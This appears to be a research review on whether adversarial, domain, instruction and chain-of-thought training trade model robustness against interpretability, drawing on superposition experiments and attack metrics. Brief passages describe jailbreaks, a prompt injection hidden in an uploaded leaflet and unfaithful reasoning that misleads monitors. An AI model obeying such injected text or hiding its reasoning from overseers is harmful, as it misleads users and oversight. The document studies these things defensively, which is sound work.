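# Interpretability and adversarial robustness in large language models: whether training for one costs the other

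## The claimed trade-off and how its two sides are measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers want these models to be both interpretable and robust. Interpretability is how far a person can correctly identify what in the input or inside the model produced an output. Robustness is how little the model's behaviour worsens when its input changes. The claimed trade-off is that when training after pretraining (a model's first, general training) improves one property, it damages the other.

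A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a pretrained model, continuing its training on a smaller and more specific set of texts, so that it answers questions about medicines. Suppose a pharmacist asks whether two drugs are safe together, words the question in ten ways, and gets the same correct answer each time. The model is steady on this question, but the pharmacist still cannot tell which words determined the answer. The model may have used both drug names and the mention of kidney disease, or it may have used only one drug name, because warnings surrounded that name everywhere in the training texts. The ten matching answers fit both explanations, but a model that responds to the single name will give a wrong answer when that drug appears in a safe combination.

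Chen and Ji (2022) pointed out in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* that the usual adversarial training procedure does not check whether a model has the same reasons for its predictions on a text and on an altered version of it. It attacks the model by swapping words for synonyms, then fine-tunes it on the altered texts until it predicts the same correct label for both versions. Chen and Ji's method, FLAT, aims to keep both the predictions and the reasons the same. It made predictions and explanations more stable in four text classifiers under two attacks. Stable explanations can still be wrong, but the result is a first sign that robustness and interpretability need not conflict.

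The claim has four parts, one for each common kind of further training. The first is that adversarial training makes a model more robust to attacks and changed prompts but harder to interpret. The second is that domain fine-tuning, on the text or tasks of one field such as law or medicine, makes a model more robust on that field's questions but also harder to interpret. The third is that instruction tuning, on pairs of instructions and good responses, makes a model's behaviour more transparent but its facts less reliable. The fourth is that training on chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, has the same two effects as instruction tuning.

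No published study appears to state all four parts together or test them on the same models. The pattern comes from combining separate findings, each with its own models, tasks and measures. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) comes closest. It covers models that take images as well as text and were trained through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. Given misleading reasoning, some of these models still answered correctly, but their answers did not follow from the chain of thought. Others followed the misleading reasoning faithfully to a wrong conclusion. This is a trade-off if interpretability means that the answer follows from the written reasoning, and robustness means that the answer stays correct when that reasoning is misleading. The same experiments also found that fine-tuning raised benchmark accuracy but could make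 the written reasoning both less reliable and less robust to changes of context, in which case the two properties fell together.

Not all findings on individual parts of the claim support it. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) links characteristics of fine-tuning datasets to how well the resulting models withstand attack, so domain fine-tuning may make a model either less robust or more robust. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that adversarial training made a small model's internals simpler on most measures.

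### What the four kinds of training do

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. For every token, a head computes attention weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one and determine how much the head takes from each token available to it. The lists passed from one layer to the next are the model's hidden activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

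Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its loss. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30 nats.

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst input that an opponent could make:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

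Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for the correct output, δ for a change to the input and S for the set of changes that the trainer allows. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The minimum outside is the defence, in which the trainer adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these worst losses. The training directly protects only against changes in S. If S holds only synonym swaps, for example, the model gets no direct protection against an attacker who appends a whole paragraph.

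S can also hold small shifts of the embeddings, which need not correspond to any real word but which a program can find quickly by calculus. Elimadi used this kind. The attack took ten steps in the direction that raised the loss and, after each one, pulled the result back inside a limit of 5 to 10 percent of the average embedding's length. The training then minimised a mixture of the two losses:

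$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

with α at 0.2 or 0.5. The clean share keeps ordinary text in the training, so the model has a reason to stay competent on it.

Domain fine-tuning usually keeps the ordinary loss and changes the training texts, but it still alters the hidden activations. *The Impact of Domain Adaptation on the Activation Space of LLMs* compares base, instruction-tuned and domain-adapted models in law and medicine and reports consistent shifts whose size varies by model. Such shifts are not evidence that a model has become harder to interpret, because activations can move to a different region of the space without the model's computation becoming more entangled.

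Instruction tuning trains a model on tasks phrased as requests ("Does the second sentence follow from the first?"), each paired with the desired response. This can greatly improve the model's ability to do tasks. In Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, the small model Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.051 before instruction tuning and 0.479 after it, on kinds of task absent from its training. The score is Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a reference answer reappears, in order, in the model's answer. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version therefore partly means comparing a model that cannot do the task with one that can.

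Developers may train a model to produce chains of thought using worked reasoning, often written by a stronger model, or they may reward right answers and let the model find reasoning that leads to them. A user can also get a chain of thought from a model without this training by asking for it. Much of the evidence on chains of thought comes from such prompting, so we can learn little from it about the effects of training.

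### Three senses of robustness

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe robustness as the degree to which an output stays stable or correct when the input is perturbed or comes from a new distribution. They list seven dimensions of robustness, including resistance to attack and fairness under stress, and criticize the field's lack of a standard definition. Three senses of robustness matter for the claimed trade-off.

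Adversarial robustness is how little a model's behaviour worsens when an attacker chooses how to change its input. In the hospital, an attacker might hide a line in an uploaded leaflet that tells the model to call every combination safe. The attacker looks for the worst case, and one success in a thousand tries may be enough.

Prompt robustness is how little a model's answer changes when somebody rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning and is not trying to attack the model. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, treat it as a problem in its own right and trace the lack of it to a systematic shift that rewording causes in the outputs of a model's components. For long outputs, "the same answer" has to be defined carefully. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) starts from the observation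 that a reworded prompt seldom damages a whole text evenly, and that most of the wording may survive while one name, relation or conclusion changes.

Factual robustness is how well a model keeps to correct facts when the prompt is misleading, insistent or altered. For example, the pharmacist might write, "My colleague has already confirmed that these two are safe, so just give me the dose." A model that resists this may still change its answer when the question is formatted as a bulleted list. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong answer to all ten wordings has perfect prompt robustness but is no use to the hospital.

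### Three senses of interpretability

Input attribution scores each token of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output. One family of methods computes the scores from gradients or attention weights and needs access to the model's internals. Another removes or masks tokens and measures how the output's probability changes, which also works on a commercial service that hides its parameters, provided it reports probabilities. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) distinguishes both from the explanations that models write about themselves. Attributions can be unstable. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a method scored each turn of a conversation by how much it contributed to an unsafe reply. When the experimenters paraphrased the user's turns, the old and new scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.419, where 1 would mean an unchanged order.

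A model's internal structure consists of the components and activations that carry out a computation. A small case in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) shows why it needs to be examined separately. Llama 3.2 3B was asked to count repeated tokens, and the right answer was 10. It answered 10 under both a "how many" wording and a "tally" wording, but the activations entering a late layer corresponded to the digit 10 in one case and to 8 in the other. Under the original wording, the activations again corresponded to 10, but the model answered 14. One model and five wordings are thin evidence, but they are enough to establish that a model can reach the same answer from different internal states and different answers from the same state.

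A model's written reasoning is the first explanation a reader sees. It is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually computed. A chain of thought can be plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, without being faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that developers have widely adopted chains of thought for transparency, and that their value for oversight depends on their being faithful. If the reasoning omits something that influenced the model, a person monitoring it gets a false sense of security. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) tests faithfulness by scoring how well a model's chain of thought agrees with evidence from its activations, for instance on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards one option.

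Interpretability and robustness each have three senses, which makes nine possible trade-offs, and the four-part claim covers more than one of them. One half of the claim is that adversarial training makes models steadier under attack and rewording but makes their internal structure and attributions harder to read. The other half is that chain-of-thought training makes models' written reasoning more transparent but makes them less reliable on facts. Evidence for one trade-off therefore can't be applied to another without a separate test.

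Measurements support this caution. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, scored seven models on four benchmarks in six ways. Accuracy, consistency and robustness to rewording rose and fell together, partly because all three depend on the same extracted answers. The logical coherence of the written steps, measured by counting contradictions between neighbouring sentences, had no significant correlation with any other score. This does not prove independence, because coherence is a weaker property than faithfulness and 28 data points are few, but robust answers were not a reliable sign of coherent reasoning in this study. Different kinds of input attribution can also differ in stability. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proves that training effects that stabilise other attributions often fail to stabilise those based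 on standard attention weights.

### The basic measures

The attack-induced loss increase is the loss on attacked text minus the loss on clean text:

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{attacked}} - L_{\text{clean}}$$

If an attack lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss rises by 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61 nats. In Elimadi's experiment, the loss rose by 1.642 nats in the ordinary model and by 0.362 in the most robust one. This means the attack divided the typical probability of the correct token by about 5.2 in the ordinary model and by about 1.4 in the robust one. Because a weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is, Elimadi compared a one-step attack with the ten-step attack and accepted a robust model only if the two losses were within 0.10 nats of each other. Four of the six adversarially trained models passed.

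Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. Changing who or what judges success can change the rate even if the model stays the same. *Objective Matters* (2026) used the same classifier throughout to judge success. It tested five jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training), including role-play and translation into Zulu.

An average ASR also hides which attacks succeed. A model with an ASR of 10 percent on each of four channels has the same average as one with 0, 0, 0 and 40 percent, but an attacker who can choose the channel will find the second far easier to attack. *TRACER* (2026), which studies hostile instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves, therefore reports both the overall level of robustness and how it varies across channels. After training on attacks delivered through the output of software tools,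 its final model had an ASR of 15.0 to 20.2 percent across four ways of presenting the hostile text, a range of 5.2 points.

The simplest measure of prompt robustness is the spread, which is accuracy under the best wording minus accuracy under the worst. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a gap of up to 76 points between formats that differ only in things like spacing, capital letters and separators. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests, Llama 3.2 1B had a spread of 0.419 Rouge-L after standard instruction tuning, and gaps of 40 to 57 percent of performance remained after every training method they tried.

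The spread in accuracy across wordings can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose one wording gets questions 1 to 50 of a hundred right and another gets questions 51 to 100 right. Both score 50 percent, so the spread is zero, although the model changed between right and wrong on every question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) makes this objection to averaged accuracy and counts the changes question by question. Sadrieh found that 54 percent of the variability on single examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, so few wordings are simply good or bad. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested each multiple-choice question in six wordings. On average, models gave one consistent answer to 70 to 85 percent of the questions and two, three or four different answers to the rest.

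Şenol and colleagues use a score that detects such changes. They take only the questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording, pose each in three altered versions and report the share of correct answers. If a model gets three questions right at first and then answers three, two and one of their altered versions correctly, its score is 6/9, or 0.67. Using only questions the model first got right prevents a model that is always wrong from being rated as robust.

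On the side of interpretability, attention entropy is a number for how evenly a head spreads its weights a over the tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

If a head's attention weights on four tokens are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the large weight contributes 0.138 to the entropy and each small one 0.150, for a total of about 0.59 nats. Four equal weights of 0.25 give ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. Low entropy means that a person has fewer tokens to look at. The maximum grows with the length of the prompt, so a fair comparison needs prompts of equal length or entropies divided by their maximum. Entropy also doesn't depend on which token gets the weight, so a head that concentrates on the wrong instruction scores as well as one that concentrates equally on the right one. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) measures the focus on the intended instruction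 directly, layer by layer.

Comprehensiveness tests an attribution by acting on it. The experimenter removes the k tokens with the highest scores and records how far the probability of the original answer falls:

$$C_k = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without its top } k \text{ tokens})$$

If the answer "unsafe" has a probability of 0.90 and drops to 0.35 when both drug names are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.55. Removing two random words instead gives a baseline. If that lowers the probability only to 0.88, the attribution has found words that matter. *JoPA* (2024) reports such a baseline for two 7-billion-parameter chat models. On one dataset, masking random tokens left the probability ratio at about 0.958, and only masking essential tokens changed the output substantially. Removal-based scores also have faults, because a prompt with missing words is unlike the text the model was trained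 on.

### What would count as a trade-off

Interpretability and adversarial robustness trade off only if the same training improves one and worsens the other while the model's performance on the task stays equal.

To show that a training method causes a difference between models, a study needs a control model that differs only in that method. Models from different companies differ in data, size and architecture, so a gap between them can't be attributed to the training method alone. Elimadi started every model from the same copy of GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, and trained each on the same billion tokens in the same order over 1,908 updates. The ordinary and adversarially trained models differed only in the loss function.

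Equal skill matters because a model that has partly lost an ability may look simpler only because it has less computation left to find. Elimadi's main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right word is "Mary". All seven models scored between 99.4 and 99.6 percent, so their internals could be compared fairly. On a second task, which required naming a year later than the one in the prompt, the ordinary model scored 0.671 and the most robust one scored 0.442, so Elimadi did not treat that task as an independent matched comparison.

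A model's confidence can also distort comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the answer's probability when the top tokens are removed. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.33 in one model and from 0.60 to 0.20 in another, their comprehensiveness scores are 0.66 and 0.40, even though both probabilities fell by two thirds. So if training only makes a model less confident, its raw score will fall even though the model is no less interpretable.

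A trade-off also requires a real gain in robustness. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried putting all the wordings of an example into the same training step. This narrowed the spread in performance between wordings compared with using one wording per step, but mainly because the best wordings got worse. The spread alone would have suggested that robustness had improved, and any accompanying loss of readability would have looked like evidence of a trade-off.

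Even when training does improve one property and worsen the other, the trade-off may be specific to that training method. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (2025) measures robustness and accuracy in image models throughout fine-tuning and plots the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations where neither property can improve without the other getting worse. The frontier varied with the fine-tuning method and the difficulty of the task. Methods that updated information-rich middle parts of the network, such as the attention layers, balanced the two better than methods that updated everything or only the outer layers.

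## Theory: why robust training could make a model easier or harder to read

In theory, adversarial training could make a network easier or harder to read. To withstand attack, a network has to stop relying on faint patterns that mean nothing to a person, and it benefits from keeping its internal features separate. Both changes should make it easier to read. But training can also make a network robust by spreading a computation over more tokens and components, which leaves a person more to inspect. Researchers have tested the arguments for easier reading far more than the arguments for harder reading, mostly on image classifiers and networks small enough to analyse completely.

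### Robust and non-robust features in image models

The first evidence came from image classifiers between 2018 and 2020. An attacker can change the pixels of a dog picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier labels it "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced this to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. A robust feature, such as the shape of an ear, still predicts the right label after an attack.

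To test the idea, they altered pictures until a classifier assigned each one to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the picture with that class. Some pictures in the new training set, for example, looked like dogs but were labelled "cat". When the wrong classes were chosen at random, only the non-robust patterns added by the attack matched the labels. A new network trained on these pictures still learned to classify ordinary ones. They also built a dataset that kept only robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that ordinary training on this dataset gave a network some resistance to attack.

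Robust image models also turned out to have clearer saliency maps. A saliency map is an input attribution for pictures: it marks each pixel by how strongly the output reacts to a small change there. A short calculation suggests why adversarial training would clean it up. For a small attack of length at most ε, the worst loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2$$

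The last term is the length of the gradient, the same quantity that many saliency maps display. Adversarial training therefore roughly penalises sensitivity, so the network keeps only the reactions to pixel patterns that reduce its ordinary loss by more than they add to the penalty. Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that penalising the gradient directly improves both saliency maps and robustness. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, list further image results that support this link, including findings that robust models learn more interpretable features and align more closely with human perception. Much of this early evidence concerns how sensible the maps and features look to people, and a map that looks sensible can still be unfaithful to the model.

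Later work questioned parts of the account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, a network that discards them loses something a person would have understood. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether non-robust features are useful enough to count as features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights and would still work if those features were removed. Researchers also dispute whether any of the image results apply to text, where an attacker swaps whole words.

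### How overlapping features help an attacker

The account based on non-robust features concerns patterns in the data, while another account starts from how a network stores features internally. In many networks a feature, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the strength of the feature is how far the activations extend in that direction. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

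Overlap has a cost. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. When a later part of the network reads feature j from the activations h, it gets

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the true strength of feature j. The sum is interference from the other active features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j. Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the sum stays small and the network can learn a threshold that filters it out.

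An attacker can make the small contributions add up. Suppose a target feature overlaps each of 50 other features by 0.1, and the attacker changes each of the 50 by 0.02 without changing the target. Each change shifts the reading of the target by only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, but together they shift it by 50 × 0.002 = 0.1. With no overlap, the shift would be zero. If the signs of the 50 changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.014. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore block the accidental interference but not the attack.

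How much the attacker gains from overlap depends on how the change to the features is limited. If the attacker may move every feature, including the target, by up to 0.02, the reading shifts by 0.02 directly and 0.10 through interference, six times the shift in a network without overlap. If the limit is instead on the total (Euclidean) length of the change, the best attack shifts the reading only about 22 percent more than it would without overlap, because √(1 + 50 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.22. The advantage grows with the number of overlapping features, and the attacker can exploit interference again at each layer, because a false activation in one layer is part of the input to the next.

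Superposition also makes a network hard to read. A neuron that serves several unrelated features may be active because of any of them, so seeing it active isn't enough to tell which one the network has detected. If adversarial training reduces the overlap, it should make the network both more robust and easier to read.

### Tests in small networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first tested the link. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list and then tries to rebuild the original:

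$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The experimenter controls superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. The network stores only as many features as it has dimensions when inputs are dense, and more when they are sparse. Because the experimenter knows the true features, they can calculate from the weights exactly how many the network has stored per dimension.

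Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to 10 percent of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable as one without it, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. In a brief trial, adversarial training reduced superposition but eliminated it only when attacks reached 80 percent of the input's length. An attack that large replaces most of the input, so the trial suggests that robust training under realistic limits reduces superposition without removing it. The researchers declined to say how far superposition explains attacks on real networks.

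Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the test to ask both whether superposition affects vulnerability and whether robust training affects superposition. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying the probability that a feature was present from 100 to 10 percent. Networks with more superposition were again more vulnerable. They then trained new networks for 150,000 steps on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

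In the first experiment, changing the sparsity changes the inputs as well as the superposition, which confounds the comparison between networks. The second experiment avoids this problem by using adversarial training, which changes the superposition while the input distribution stays the same, and the trend still appeared.

The amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features settled into pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Such a pair can share one dimension almost harmlessly, because when one feature is active, it pushes the other's reading below zero, and ReLU sets that to zero. Robust networks were also often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

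Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined the arrangement of features itself. Their small network received pieces of evidence for several classes and had to name the class with the most total evidence. They could recompute the right answer after every attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the right answer did not. They proved that, in the linear version of this network, the best attack from one class to another changes each input in proportion to how much its direction lines up with the difference between the two class directions. The changes found by a standard search for attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. Random directions scored 0.

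When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues then varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs the network classified correctly after an attack. Ordinary mistakes also lower this share, so it can be below 100 percent even without superposition.

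| Robust accuracy | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding lowered robustness at both widths, although the wider network coped better with the same crowding.

Stevinson and colleagues found a limit to the theory when they tested it on real pictures. They trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and varied its width. When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, interference predicted much of the attacks' structure. The predicted and actual effects on classes that were neither source nor target had a correlation of 0.89, which fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. Widening the layer changed the structure of the attacks but gave almost no protection.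 Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 percent at the narrowest width to 13.8 percent at the widest, while accuracy on clean pictures rose from 57.6 to 89.1 percent. The attacks may have exploited overlap in earlier layers or some other weakness. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis also studied a real image classifier, ResNet18, in versions trained against attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active features out of many. With the same number of active features, the SAE rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In a separate comparison, a multi-step attack raised the number of active features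 in the last stage from about 126 to 351, close to what one would expect if attacks work by causing many small interferences. Both findings rely on a proxy for superposition, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to change directly in ResNet18. A network's activations could be easier for an SAE to rebuild for some other reason, though they could not think of one.

### Which features a robust network gives up

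If robust training reduces superposition, the network must be storing fewer features or storing them more weakly. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect this with the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. He used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and counted a feature as dropped if the length of its weight column was nearly zero. The adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one at each of four sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90.

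Elimadi then chose in advance which 30 features would be robust and multiplied their values by 6.0. He multiplied the values of the other 70, the non-robust features, by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels, so the adversarial training caused the difference.

The exact match is less striking than it looks because non-robust features are defined here as faint ones. Given the published settings, the attack has a total length of roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack is therefore several times larger than it needs to be to erase any of the 70 faint features, and the network can ignore them with little increase in error. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which the effect appears, leaving out levels at which both networks dropped most features or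 kept all of them. The further claim that the dropped features had the most harmful interference is doubtful because the printed formula compares the 20 hidden units with one another, not the 100 features.

The experiment does support a plausible mechanism, in which adversarial training removes features that are weak compared with the attack, so the remaining features need to overlap less. The same mechanism explains why a more readable model may also be less capable. Gorton and Lewis describe superposition as a way for a small network to imitate a larger one, so losing superposition reduces the network's capacity. A weak feature can also be important. In the hospital's model, a mention of kidney disease might produce only a weak signal and yet determine whether a combination of drugs is safe. A model that had dropped this feature would be easier to read partly because it contained less information.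 Ruling out this explanation for a gain in readability would require comparing models of equal skill.

### Why robustness could spread a computation out

The case for "harder" begins with how an attention head combines tokens. Each token supplies a value vector, the information that the head can copy from it, and the head's output is the sum of these vectors weighted by attention:

$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

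Training against attacks on single tokens could reward attention heads for spreading their attention over more tokens. Suppose the attention weights stay fixed and an attacker changes one token's value vector by a length of 1. The head's output then moves by that token's attention weight, so the attacker can move it by 0.85 if the head puts 0.85 of its attention on one token, but by only 0.25 if the head spreads its attention evenly over four. More diffuse attention would have higher entropy and leave a person four tokens to inspect instead of one.

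This is an illustration, not an experimental result, and it assumes, among other things, that the attacker can change the most important token. An attacker who can only append a leaflet to the pharmacist's question may control a token to which the concentrated head gives a weight of just 0.05. Changing that token moves the concentrated head's output by 0.05 and the even head's by 0.25, so a head that concentrates on the right token is safer against this kind of attack.

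The attacker can also change the attention weights. A head computes each token's weight by raising e to the power of the token's score and dividing by the total for all tokens. If the attacker raises one token's score by 2.83, its exponential becomes 17 times larger. This would raise a token's weight from 0.05 to 0.47 in the concentrated head, and any token's weight from 0.25 to 0.85 in the even head. The even head would then be concentrated on a token the attacker chose. The formula alone therefore can't determine whether adversarial training makes attention more diffuse or more focused, because that depends on which tokens the attacker can change and how.

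Redundancy is another way to protect a computation. If three parts of a network detect the same drug interaction and a later layer follows the majority, an attacker has to corrupt two of them, but a researcher has to find three parts instead of one. Backup pathways also make it harder to test which parts matter. Suppose two pathways can each produce the answer "unsafe" with a probability of 0.90. Removing either one leaves the probability at 0.90, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would eliminate the answer. In a 2024 proposal, Bereska mentions a real counterpart, the hydra effect, in which a model keeps an ability after researchers disable the circuit responsible for it.

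The closest experimental evidence concerns dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with dropout to judge whether groups of bits contained an odd number of ones. The effective number of features fell by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. Earlier work had found that dropout spreads features over several neurons, and one might expect this redundancy to increase superposition. But Bereska and colleagues attribute the drop to each feature taking up more neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.

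If that is right, a network can have fewer features but more parts, because it stores each feature in more places. This makes it simpler by one measure, but makes any single computation longer to trace. However, dropout damages the network at random, while an attacker chooses the target and may pick a point that all the copies depend on. The dropout result therefore does not show that adversarial training produces the same redundancy.

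### When adversarial training adds features

The superposition account implies that adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a range of image classifiers and found that it does not. To count features in networks whose true features are unknown, they first apply an SAE and compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

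$$F=e^{H(p)}$$

Here H(p) is the entropy of the shares, calculated the same way as attention entropy. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, F is only about 1.8, because the rarely used features add little. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In small networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

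They adversarially trained networks of several designs and widths on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and varied the number of classes on the first two. With two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60 percent, and it fell further on the clothing pictures, which are harder to classify than the digits. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

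Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern by the ratio of the task's demands to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attack, while one that is already full has to give up some features to make room. Both can happen in the same network. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and deep layers gained up to four times their original number, but the gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

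The explanation does not cover all of their data. In some three-class tasks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it, and some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. Still, it might reconcile their ResNet-18 result with Gorton and Lewis's. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so a network of the same design would have much less spare capacity than on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Some of the disagreement could also come from the measures, since one group measured the error of an SAE and the other measured the spread of its activity.

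A network can gain features without becoming harder to read, and a network with only a few features could be hard to read if no one can name them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training may replace meaningless shortcuts with a larger number of features that people can understand. Their measure counts features whether or not people can understand them, so an increase under adversarial training contradicts the simple superposition account but does not by itself establish a trade-off between robustness and interpretability.

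### What the accounts predict for language models

If the account based on non-robust features is right, adversarial training should shift a language model's attributions from brittle cues towards the words a person would cite, but only when the training attacks disturb those cues. If the hospital's model relies on a single drug name and the attacks change only the surrounding words, its predictions could become very stable while still depending on the wrong cue.

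If the superposition account is right, a robust language model should store fewer features, and an SAE with a fixed number of active features should reconstruct its activations more accurately. In an ordinary model, attacked prompts should activate more features than clean ones. Language models certainly crowd many features into few dimensions, as the account requires. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B predicts the next token from a vocabulary of more than 128,000 using activations with 4,096 dimensions. They also doubt that larger models avoid the problem, because text contains many rare but useful concepts and larger models seem to store more of them. If adversarial training removes the weakest features first, the model will probably lose rare facts, so it might become easier to read while its factual robustness declines.

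If robustness instead comes from spreading and redundancy, attention entropy should rise where the attacker can reach the important tokens. Removing the few highest-scoring tokens should lower the answer's probability by less than it did before robust training. Circuits, the subsets of components that suffice for one behaviour, should grow, and disabling a single component should have less effect.

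These predictions also depend on how demanding the task is relative to the model's capacity. Predicting general text is demanding, so a small model trained adversarially on it should lose features, as the ten-class networks did. A large model that learns only to tell safe requests from unsafe ones has a simpler task and may have spare capacity, so it could gain features instead. Bereska and colleagues did not train any language model adversarially, so their work does not test this extension. A robust language model could also have both fewer features and larger circuits, so a study has to measure the two separately.

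## Controlled experiments on the internals of adversarially trained models

Testing these predictions about features and circuits requires two language models that differ only in adversarial training, and evidence that this training made one more robust.

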